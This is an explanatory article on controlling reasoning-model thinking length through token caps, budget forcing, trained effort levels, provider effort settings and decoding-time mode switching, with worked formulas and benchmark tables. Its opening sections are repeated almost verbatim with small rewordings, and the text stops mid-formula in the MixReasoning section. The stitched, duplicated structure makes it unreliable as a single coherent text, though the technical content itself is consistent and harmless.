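# Controlling how long a reasoning model thinks: token budgets, effort levels, decoding-time controllers and their limits

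## How reasoning models spend tokens and where the spending can be controlled

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate work before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the format common. The intermediate work often improves the answer, especially in mathematics, science and programming, and it often makes up most of what the model writes. Because providers charge by the token and models write tokens one after another, the length of this work largely determines both the price of an answer and the wait for it. Researchers and providers have built several ways to adjust that length for each request. These methods differ mainly in who or what decides the length, and the main dispute is over which method gives the most accuracy per token.

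### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token = v | text so far) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Here z_v is the score of token v, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The serving software picks one token from this distribution, usually by sampling from some version of the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. After "7 × 8 =" nearly all the probability is on one token, while at the start of a proof it may be spread over many. Some control methods use that spread as a sign of difficulty.

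A reasoning model writes its chain of thought in a thinking block, which closes with an end marker, and then writes its answer. The model stops reasoning when it generates the marker, which it predicts like any other token. Software can also insert the marker early, and the model then has to answer from the reasoning it has produced so far.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, used this method to measure how much partial reasoning improves accuracy. They stopped Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at fixed points on 500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, closed the reasoning block and took the option with the highest probability. Runs that had already finished kept their own answers. Accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Runs left to finish reached 76.8%. Raising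 the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens added less than six points, compared with almost ten for the first 512 tokens.

Customers pay for these thinking tokens, though they often cannot read them. Two developer documentation pages, Anthropic's *Thinking* and OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, state that hidden reasoning is billed as output. In OpenAI's sample usage record, the model wrote 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were visible to the customer. According to the same page, a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

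### Why length costs time and memory

A model computes vectors called keys and values for every token it processes. The attention mechanism uses these vectors when processing later tokens, so the serving software stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In the first pass, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. It then generates its output one token per step, which is called decoding.

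Decoding is slow because each step reads the model's weights and the request's cache from memory to produce a single token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that an NVIDIA H100 chip serving one request at a time uses less than one percent of its arithmetic capacity because it spends the time waiting for memory. *Cassandra* (2026) reports that decoding took 98% of the total time on a consumer graphics card, even when prompt and output were equally long. Decoding takes an even larger share for reasoning workloads, at over 99% of the running time according to Arif, Maurya and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs*.

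So the delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but slightly faster because the cache grows too. Singh gives 327,680 bytes of cache per token for Meta's Llama-3-70B, so 10,000 thinking tokens add about 3.3 GB. That is small next to the 140 GB of weights, but a server handles many requests at once. The requests share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own cache. At about 43 requests of that length, the caches together are as large as the weights.

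One customer's long reasoning chain can also slow down other customers' requests. Arif and colleagues sent 10,000 requests to a small reasoning model on a single GPU and let the software run as many at once as it could. The cache filled almost immediately, and the scheduler had to suspend some requests and later redo part of their work. Providers therefore have reasons to care about reasoning length apart from what customers want to pay.

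### Overthinking and underthinking

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early description of overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was correct and ended at token 39. The pattern held on three sets of school and competition mathematics problems, where the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer.

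More recently, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut each chain of thought at many points, sampled 16 answers from every cut, and found the earliest point at which accuracy reached its maximum for that chain. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.03 percentage points below the maximum.

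I would not read the 9.03 points as a forecast of what better stopping can gain.

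## How reasoning models spend tokens and where the spending can be controlled

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate work before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the format common. The intermediate work often improves the answer, especially in mathematics, science and programming, and it often makes up most of what the model writes. Because providers charge by the token and models write tokens one after another, the length of this work largely determines both the price of an answer and the wait for it. Researchers and providers have built several ways to adjust that length for each request. These methods differ mainly in who or what decides the length, and the main dispute is over which gives the most accuracy per token.

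### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token = v | text so far) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Here z_v is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The serving software picks one token from this distribution, usually at random, weighted by the probabilities or an adjusted version of them. It appends the token to the text, runs the model again, and repeats the process until the model emits a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. Some control methods use the spread of the distribution as a sign of difficulty. After "7 × 8 =" nearly all the probability is on one continuation, while at the start of a proof it may be spread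 over many.

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought in a thinking block, which closes with an end marker, and then writes its answer. The model predicts the marker like any other token and stops thinking when it generates it. Software can also insert the marker early, and the model then has to answer from the reasoning it has produced so far.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, used this trick to measure how much partial reasoning improves accuracy. They stopped Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at fixed points on 500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, closed the block and took the option with the highest probability. Runs that had already finished kept their own answers. Accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Runs left to finish reached 76.8%. Accuracy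 rose more over the first 512 tokens (9.6 points) than between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens (5.8 points).

Customers pay for these thinking tokens even though they often cannot read them. Two developer documentation pages, Anthropic's *Thinking* and OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, both state that hidden reasoning is billed as output. In OpenAI's sample usage record, 1,024 of the response's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 that the customer can see. According to the same page, a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

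### Why length costs time and memory

A model computes vectors called keys and values for every token it processes. The attention mechanism uses these vectors when processing later tokens, so the serving software stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In the first pass, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. It then generates output one token per step, which is called decoding.

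Decoding is slow because each step must read the model's weights and the request's cache from memory to produce a single token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that an NVIDIA H100 serving one request at a time uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity because memory cannot supply data fast enough. *Cassandra* (2026) reports that decoding took 98% of the total time on a consumer graphics card, even when the prompt and output were equally long. The share is even higher for reasoning workloads, at over 99% of the running time according to Arif, Maurya and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs*.

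So the delay grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of tokens, because the cache grows too. For Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, Singh gives 327,680 bytes of cache per token. A chain of 10,000 thinking tokens adds about 3.3 GB, which is small next to the 140 GB of weights. But a server handles many requests at once, and although they share one reading of the weights, each needs its own cache. With about 43 requests of that length, the caches together are as large as the weights.

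One customer's long reasoning chain can also slow down other customers' requests. Arif and colleagues sent 10,000 requests to a small reasoning model on a single GPU and let the software run all of them at once. The cache filled almost immediately, and the scheduler had to suspend requests in progress and later redo part of their work. Providers therefore have their own reasons to care about reasoning length, apart from what customers want to pay.

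### Overthinking and underthinking

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early description of overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first solution was correct and took only 39. The pattern held on three sets of math problems, from elementary school to competition level. When a response contained the correct answer, the first solution already had it more than 92% of the time.

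Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more recent measurement in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut each chain of thought at many points, sampled 16 answers from every cut, and found where that chain's accuracy first reached its maximum. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.03 percentage points below the maximum.

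The second figure is an upper bound on what better stopping could recover, and probably a loose one. Guan and colleagues picked the best point for each chain with hindsight, and the highest of many noisy readings tends to overstate the true peak. More wasted tokens also don't necessarily mean a larger loss in accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

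Underthinking is failing to do enough work on the step that needs it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* and illustrated it with another response from QwQ-32B-Preview, to a hard problem about two ellipses. The model started on a sound approach, dropped it after 411 tokens, went through 24 more lines of thought and ended on an unsupported guess at token 7,681. The paper also estimates that over 70% of wrong responses contain at least one approach that would have led to the right answer. That estimate is less reliable than the example because it depends on other models as judges, which wrongly approved about 18% of bad approaches in a check. If such errors were independent, the judges would wrongly approve at least one approach in about 63% of responses with five bad approaches.

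A response that underthinks in this way is long, so limiting its length would not fix the problem. Other researchers use "underthinking" to mean a chain of reasoning that is too short. *MixReasoning* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to compressed reasoning that has lost a pivotal step. *When2Think* (2026) treats overthinking and underthinking as a single problem of how to allocate tokens. This view seems more useful because the same model can use 900 tokens on a sum and too few on the one hard step of a proof.

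### Accuracy against cost

Comparisons of control methods rely mainly on two metrics, pass@1 and mean tokens. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model answers correctly with one attempt at each. Because sampling is random, careful experimenters average it over several runs; Lu and colleagues use five. Mean tokens is the average number of tokens the model generates per question. It approximates compute fairly well within one model but poorly across model families, because each family splits text into tokens differently.

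One setting dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on one of the two. The accuracy–efficiency frontier is the set of settings that no alternative dominates. Take four settings of an imaginary model:

| Setting | Pass@1 | Mean tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no thinking | 60% | 500 | yes |
| B: low effort | 72% | 2,000 | yes |
| C: fixed cutoff | 70% | 3,000 | no, B dominates it |
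| D: high effort | 78% | 8,000 | yes |

C is never the best choice, and the choice among A, B and D depends on how much a right answer is worth. If output costs $10 per million tokens, moving from A to B adds 1.5 cents per question and 12 percentage points of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than 12.5 cents. Moving from B to D adds 6 cents and 6 points, so it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than one dollar.

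Differences on real frontiers are harder to distinguish. The two-percentage-point gap between B and C would amount to four questions on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198, and a single run could easily reverse it. Tokens spent per correct answer can also mislead when used as the only measure. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B solved substantially more of the harder tasks with reasoning on, even though switching it off cut output from about 11,000 tokens to 1,900 and tokens per correct answer from about 32,000 to 8,100.

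Carlon and colleagues point out that the frontier, which plots final accuracy against finished length, also doesn't show whether a control improves the first 1,000 tokens of reasoning or merely makes the model stop sooner.

### Four places to intervene

The length of reasoning is open to adjustment at four places, and each goes with a position on who or what should decide:

- The request. The caller decides, by sending a token budget or an effort level along with the question.
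- The decoding loop. The decoder decides, through a rule that reads the model's own signals as it writes and then shortens, expands or ends the reasoning.
- The model's weights. Training decides, by teaching the model to reason briefly before any request arrives.
- A retry after checking the answer. A failed check decides, so that every question starts cheap and only the failures get expensive reasoning.

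With a perfect check that used no tokens, running B first and retrying only the failures with D would take the imaginary model about 2,000 + 0.28 × 8,000 = 4,240 tokens per question, roughly half as many as D alone, with accuracy at least as high. In practice the total would be larger, since the questions that fail are likely to be the ones on which high effort runs long. Many tasks, such as giving legal advice, also have no check comparable to running tests on code.

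Real systems control spending at more than one point. An effort level is part of the request, but it works only because the model was trained to respond to it. Some methods that switch modes during decoding depend on a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Software can add these extra weights at adjustable strength.

The available controls also depend on access to the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model can intervene anywhere. A customer of a hosted model can generally control only the request and whether to retry it, because the provider doesn't give customers access to the decoding loop or the weights.

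In principle, deciding later allows a decision to use more information. Guan and colleagues used perfect hindsight to compute the best possible frontier for three kinds of decision, which were whether to think at all on each question, what token limit to set for each question, and when to stop each chain as it unfolds. Choosing a stopping point gave the highest frontier and the yes-or-no choice the lowest. This order was guaranteed, because a limit of zero or the full length reproduces the yes-or-no choice, and a free stopping point can reproduce any limit. A more informative result is that the three public methods they tested, one of each kind, all fell short of their own frontiers.

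## Letting the caller decide: token budgets and effort levels

There is a case for letting the caller, meaning the person or program that sends the request, set the amount of reasoning, because the caller knows the deadline, the price and how important the answer is. A decision made during reasoning can use more information about the question, but not about the answer's importance. For example, a pharmacist and a curious reader may ask about the same two drugs in the same words, though only the pharmacist will act on the answer.

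Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, state the case as an optimization problem. The right amount of reasoning maximizes the expected net reward:

J = E[R − λT]

Here R is the reward for the task, T is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token, in the same units as R. The more a caller values the answer, the smaller λ is relative to R.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. At that price, 10,000 extra thinking tokens cost $0.40. If they add two percentage points of accuracy, they pay off only when a right answer is worth more than $20, which rules them out for sorting customer emails but not for checking a contract. When there is a deadline, a late answer can be worth nothing. Kleinman and colleagues point out that a model that finishes a timed test too late is worth less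 than one that guesses.

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2026) add in *ORBIT* that inferring the right amount of reasoning from the question, instead of letting the caller set it, is unreliable. They compare finding the least reasoning a question needs to computing its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output), which no algorithm can do in general. This argument is weak, because a useful rule needs only a decent estimate of the minimum. Their better argument is that a model that chooses its own reasoning length gives every customer the same trade-off between accuracy and cost, which its developers fixed during training.

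The weakness of caller control is that callers often can't tell how hard a question is. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, call reasoning effort a credence good, economists' term for a service whose buyers can't judge how much they needed, even afterwards. A caller who gets a correct answer at high effort can't tell whether low effort would have been enough. The caller knows what the answer is worth, but the best evidence about difficulty appears only once the model starts working. Methods of caller control differ mainly in how much the caller has to guess about the question.

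### Budgets that the software enforces

A token cap is the simplest control. The caller sets a maximum number of output tokens, and generation stops there even if the response is unfinished. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, a cap of 4,096 tokens limits the output charge for a request to about 16 cents, while the longest output the model allows, 128,000 tokens, costs $5.12.

The cap reserves no tokens for the answer. Thinking tokens count toward it, so Anthropic warns customers who move to the new model that a response can end after the thinking block and before any text. The caller then pays for reasoning and gets no answer. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the cap applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the total cost when an agent sends many requests for one task.

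Budget forcing, from the 2025 s1 method by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, avoids the missing answer. As Kleinman and colleagues describe it, the software ends the reasoning when it reaches the requested number of tokens, and the model has to answer. If the reasoning is about to end early, the software appends the word "Wait" and the reasoning continues.

Strict forcing gives the caller the requested length, but the caller has to know what length to request. Suppose an easy question needs 500 tokens, a hard one needs 6,000, and the caller requests 3,000 for each. The model then uses 2,500 more tokens than it needs on the easy question and has to stop halfway through the hard one. Software that only cuts reasoning short and never prolongs it avoids the 2,500 extra tokens, but it still stops the model halfway through the hard question.

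Alibaba's Qwen3 models use only the cutting half. The software halts the thinking at the caller's budget, inserts a short instruction to answer from the reasoning so far, and lets the model write its answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, tested several budgets with Qwen3-14B on MATH-500:

| Setting | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 86.3% | 899 |
| 2,000-token budget | 89.6% | 2,673 |
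| 3,000-token budget | 91.2% | 3,315 |
| 4,000-token budget | 90.8% | 3,793 |
| 5,000-token budget | 92.2% | 4,136 |
| Full thinking | 94.4% | 4,904 |

One number moves the model along a fairly smooth curve. The dip at 4,000 tokens amounts to two questions out of 500, which is well within the noise. (The mean exceeds the smaller budgets, presumably because it includes the final answer.)

The curve is steeper at the top than at the bottom. Removing the 5,000-token budget adds 2.2 points for 768 tokens, compared with 3.3 points for 1,774 tokens at the bottom. A likely reason is that a 5,000-token cutoff affects few questions, so lifting it hardly changes the mean token count, and the questions it does affect are the ones that needed more reasoning. The difference could also be noise, since each percentage point represents only five questions.

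Yang and colleagues also tried two controls that work through the prompt. Asking the model to be brief gave 91.2% accuracy with 3,131 tokens, about the same as the enforced 3,000-token budget. Their own method, Mid-Think, uses two behaviors that Qwen3 learned in training. The model reasons at length after the opening word "Okay", and it answers directly after an empty thinking block. The Mid-Think prompt contains an empty thinking block followed by a second block that opens with "Okay". It gave 92.1% accuracy with 2,589 tokens, matching the accuracy of the 5,000-token budget with about five-eighths of the tokens used under that budget.

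Mid-Think gives the caller only one intermediate setting, and how close its accuracy comes to that of full thinking depends on the task. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-14B scored 62.7% with Mid-Think and 72.3% with full thinking, but Mid-Think used only a quarter as many tokens. The cue also has to match the model's training data. Replacing "Okay" with "We" lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy to roughly its level without thinking.

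An enforced cutoff may stop the reasoning in the middle of an equation. A grace period reduces that risk by allowing a limited number of extra tokens after the budget runs out, so that the reasoning can reach a natural break. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model for text, images, audio and video, evaluates a budget of 13,000 thinking tokens with a grace period of 1,024. Both fit inside a total limit of 16,384 tokens, which leaves roughly 2,000 for the answer. The comparison runs had the same total limit but no thinking budget.

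| Benchmark | Task | No budget | With budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista-Mini | math problems with images | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | questions about long documents | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| DocVQA | questions about document images | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| CharXiv | reasoning about charts | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| RefCOCO | locating objects in photographs | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| VideoMME | questions about videos | 67.5 | 70.3 |

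Four of the six scores rose by more than two points. Much of the gain may come from getting an answer out of every run, because without a budget, a chain that fills all 16,384 tokens ends with no answer. We therefore can't conclude that the reasoning beyond 13,000 tokens was harmful. NVIDIA similarly suggests that the budget stopped chains stuck in repetition loops on unfamiliar tasks, and trimmed overlong reasoning on simple questions.

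### Training a model to follow a number

A model can't plan for an enforced token budget if its input doesn't include the limit. L1, a 2025 method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, puts the budget in the prompt and trains the model to follow it. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

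One variant, L1-Exact, aims at the requested length itself. A response of n tokens to a request for n* tokens earns

r = 1[correct] − α · |n* − n|

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much a missed target costs. If α is 0.0003, a right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7. A right answer that misses by 4,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. Precision about length therefore competes with accuracy.

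L1-Max treats the number as a maximum. In the simplified form that Kleinman and colleagues give, its reward is

R̂ = R · 1[T < T_max]

so a right answer counts only if it fits. Kleinman and colleagues argue that fixed limits of this kind discourage work on hard questions. If no solution fits within T_max, every attempt scores zero and the model has no reason to try. The problem is worst early in training, when the model hasn't yet found any short solutions.

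Their own method, e1, makes the limit relative to the question. The prompt asks for a percentage of effort, r, and the model writes 16 responses. A correct response of length ℓ earns its reward only if

ℓ / T_avg < r, where T_avg = 2.5 × (mean length of the correct responses)

Suppose correct responses average 1,000 tokens on an easy question and 8,000 on a hard one. At 40% effort the limits are 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, and at 100% they are 2,500 and 20,000. If none of the 16 responses is correct, no limit applies, so the model can explore freely. The caller can ask for "40% effort" without knowing how long the solution will be.

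Kleinman and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 40,000 math problems. Both length and accuracy rose with the effort level, r. At full effort, one of the models spent about 20% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems. Among 1.5-billion-parameter models, e1 had a better trade-off between accuracy and length than L1-Exact, and a slightly better one than L1-Max at effort levels above 60%. The effort percentages don't correspond directly to token use, but a conversion fitted on 45 sample problems corrected the mismatch.

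The setting also controlled length on law, science and general-knowledge questions, although the training data contained only mathematics. Accuracy on GPQA and MMLU, two of the tests in those subjects, fell after the training. The ability to vary length carried over to new subjects better than the ability to be brief without losing accuracy.

### Effort as a price per token

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, dropped the length target altogether. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the prompt contains an effort value b between 1 and 100. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times at each of several effort values, and every response has a length penalty added to its reward:

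r_len = −min{ C_max, k(b) · ℓ / L_norm }

In this formula ℓ is the number of thinking tokens, L_norm is a reference length, and C_max is the largest possible deduction. The coefficient k(b) falls exponentially as the effort value rises:

k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here b_min is the lowest effort value used in training, k₀ is the coefficient at that value, and raising the effort by τ points divides the coefficient by e (about 2.7). Training compares a response only with other responses to the same question at the same effort, so a long high-effort answer is never compared with a short low-effort one.

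The effort value sets k(b) / L_norm, the penalty per token. This comes close to fitting the argument for caller control, since a caller can know how heavily to penalize each token without knowing how difficult the question is.

An appendix to the paper derives how length should respond to this price. Let p(ℓ) be the probability of solving a question after ℓ thinking tokens. As long as the deduction stays below C_max, the best length ℓ* is the one that maximizes p(ℓ) − k(b) · ℓ / L_norm. At that length, one more token gains exactly as much as it costs:

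p′(ℓ*) = k(b) / L_norm

The derivation then assumes that the benefit of further tokens fades exponentially, so that p′(ℓ) = a · exp(−ℓ / s). The constant a is the benefit of the first token, and s is the number of tokens over which the benefit shrinks by a factor of e. Putting both exponentials into the equation and taking logarithms gives

ℓ* = s · ln(a · L_norm / k₀) + (s / τ) · (b − b_min)

which is a straight line in b. The reason is simple. Raising the effort value by τ divides the price by e, and writing s more tokens divides the benefit by e, so τ points of effort buy s tokens.

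To see what this implies, take some invented values: k₀ = 0.8, τ = 50, b_min = 25 and L_norm = 10,000. Consider three questions on which unlimited reasoning would raise the chance of success by 80 percentage points, but at different speeds. For the easy one s is 400 tokens, for the medium one 4,000 and for the hard one 12,000. The formula gives these preferred lengths:

| Effort | k(b) | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
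|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 1,288 | 3,665 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 1,488 | 5,665 | 3,812 |
| 75 | 0.29 | 1,688 | 7,665 | 9,812 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1,888 | 9,665 | 15,812 |

On the medium question, every 25 points of effort add 2,000 tokens, but the chance of success rises by 13, then 8, then 5 percentage points. On the easy question, the setting hardly matters. On the hard one, the best policy at effort 25 is not to reason at all, because the penalty for even the first tokens outweighs their benefit. Kleinman and colleagues raised this problem about fixed token penalties, and it remains, at least in theory, at the low end of DeepSeek's scale.

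The released model didn't give up in this way. At effort 25 it still wrote 29,100 tokens per response on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. Accuracy on two agent benchmarks also rose, from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE (software engineering) and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks). The increase in effort used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens of the maximum.

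The average over eight benchmarks is a poor guide to any one of them. Accuracy on MathArena Apex rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, which accounts for more than half of the increase in the average. GPQA-Diamond gained 1.3 points and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench gained 2.6. In coding agents, accuracy often stalled or dipped at intermediate settings even as the runs got longer.

The measured lengths also depart from the theory, first because they don't rise in a straight line. The last step up to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, so it produced most of the extra tokens in the whole sweep. Responses to easy questions also didn't stay nearly constant in length. On AIME 2026, a math competition on which the model scored 100% at full effort, they grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens, a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 3 on MathArena Apex. In the invented example, the response to the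 easy question grows by a factor of only 1.5.

So the model seems to have learned to multiply the length of its thinking more than to judge whether extra tokens are worth using. Sun and colleagues came to a similar view after testing eight other models, which used more tokens at higher effort even on tasks that every level could solve. A multiplier is less useful to the caller because it adds tokens to questions that don't need them.

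DeepSeek doesn't claim that real lengths must follow the line. The effort instruction may change the model's strategy as well as its length, and agent runs differ in their number of turns. The maximum deduction also affects length, because further tokens add no penalty once a response has reached it. With the invented values and a C_max of 0.5, a response reaches the maximum after 6,250 tokens at effort 25 but only after about 28,000 at effort 100, so the pressure to be brief would disappear soonest at the setting meant to produce the shortest responses.

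### Other ways to train effort levels

Liang and colleagues' method, ORBIT, trains four specialist models and then combines them into one model with four modes. Reinforcement learning starts with a limit of 32,000 tokens and halves it three times, down to 4,000. A response that exceeds the limit gets no reward. The model from each stage becomes the specialist for one mode. ORBIT then merges the four specialists' weights into a single starting model and trains it by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes a response in one mode and the specialist for that mode scores every token.

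The version built on Qwen3-4B averaged 54.0% on five benchmarks in its lowest mode, with 2,700 tokens per response, and 71.7% in its highest, with 13,500. The original model scored 70.3% with 15,800. Switching from the lowest to the highest mode raised accuracy much more on AIME 2024 (from 59.7% to 82.6%) than on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge (from 71.7% to 74.5%).

Training all four modes at once failed because the upper three converged to nearly the same behavior. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to truncated responses dominating the training. DeepSeek did train its effort values together. The reward may explain the difference, since DeepSeek's penalty grows gradually with length, whereas a strict limit gives zero reward to any response that overruns, whether by ten tokens or ten thousand.

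OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have only three effort levels, low, medium and high, which the caller selects in the prompt. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, also has low and medium levels. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no setting that turns reasoning off. Sun and colleagues note that the lowest level with any reasoning in Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is called "high".

### What the providers offer

The large providers have moved from token budgets toward effort levels. Anthropic's older models had a budget_tokens parameter that set a thinking budget, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted both a budget and an effort level. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request contains a thinking budget. Customers instead choose one of five effort levels, which Anthropic's *Effort* describes as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

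| Level | How much Claude thinks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| low | as little as possible, and not at all on simple tasks | simple tasks that need speed and low cost |
| medium | moderately, sometimes not at all on simple questions | agent tasks that balance cost and quality |
| high | deeply on complex tasks, and on most requests that benefit | complex reasoning and difficult code |
| xhigh | more often and more deeply than at high | agent and coding tasks of over 30 minutes |
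| max | most readily, with no constraint on length | tasks that need the deepest possible analysis |

The default effort level is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. At every level, the model still determines for each request whether to think at all. The caller sets a general tendency to think more or less, and the model applies it to the question. This division suits the information each has, as long as the model estimates difficulty well.

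Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.2 resembles DeepSeek's findings about its own scale. Anthropic recommends starting at high, which already provides most of the gain in capability. Above that level the gains are uneven, and max often costs more than xhigh for only a small improvement. Customers can also steer thinking through the prompt, for example by asking for a direct answer, although in Anthropic's testing this didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above.

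Callers can still set a hard limit with the parameter max_tokens, which caps thinking and answer together. This limits the bill, but the model can hit the cap before it finishes its answer. The effort level changes how the model works without guaranteeing any particular number of tokens. When responses hit the cap, Anthropic advises customers to raise it if the question needed the reasoning and to lower the effort if it didn't. For long agent tasks, Anthropic also offers a "task budget", which gives the model an advisory token limit for the whole task.

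OpenAI uses the same five names for effort levels. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists low, medium, high, xhigh and max for that model, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol has the same levels, with medium as its default. Neither list includes "none", which Sun and colleagues could still use on the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna.

In Gemini 3, Google replaced token budgets with a thinking_level parameter that offers a few discrete levels. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes these levels as relative allowances, not strict token guarantees. Gemini 3 Pro launched without the medium level, which was planned for later, and it defaults to high.

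*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, gives some evidence of what the levels do in the newer Gemini 4 family. At low effort, Gemini 4 Argon had no reported thinking tokens, while Gemini 4 Neon averaged 787. At high effort, Argon averaged about 1,800, and the share of question families it answered correctly every time rose by 19.9 percentage points to 76.6%.

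So "low" turns thinking off in one Gemini model and not in another. DeepSeek's public service offers only low, high and max, which correspond to effort values of 50, 75 and 100, so its "low" is the midpoint of the scale. The names can also change meaning between versions of the same product. Anthropic says that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5, and advises customers to test the levels again on their own tasks.

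## Letting the decoder decide: switching between detailed and concise reasoning

An effort level applies to a whole response, but some steps in a response are harder than others. In a competition math problem, for example, finding the right substitution may be difficult, while the algebra that follows is routine. At high effort, a model also reasons at length about the algebra, and at low effort it may rush the substitution. A controller that changes the depth of reasoning during decoding could avoid both mistakes.

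An example with invented numbers illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a solution has ten steps, two of them hard. A detailed step takes 500 tokens and always succeeds. A brief step takes 100 tokens and always succeeds if the step is easy, but only half the time if it is hard.

| Policy | Tokens | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every step detailed | 5,000 | 100% |
| Every step brief | 1,000 | 25% |
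| Only the two hard steps detailed | 1,800 | 100% |
| Only one of the hard steps detailed | 1,400 | 50% |

No uniform setting achieves full accuracy with close to 1,800 tokens. Failing to expand a hard step saves 400 tokens but halves the accuracy, while expanding an easy step only wastes 400 tokens. A controller should therefore favor detail when the signal is unclear.

Real failures do seem to start at a few steps. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split a small model's solutions to competition problems into segments and used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark the invalid ones. Over 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the response, and 43.5% of the failed responses contained exactly one invalid segment.

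### How MixReasoning works

MixReasoning, by Lu and colleagues, combines two modes of reasoning in one model with a rule for switching between them. The concise mode comes from a LoRA adapter. To train it, Lu and colleagues took about 40,000 competition-style math problems, sampled ten short solutions to each from Qwen3-14B, and kept the shortest correct one as the example to imitate. If θ stands for the original weights, the model runs with

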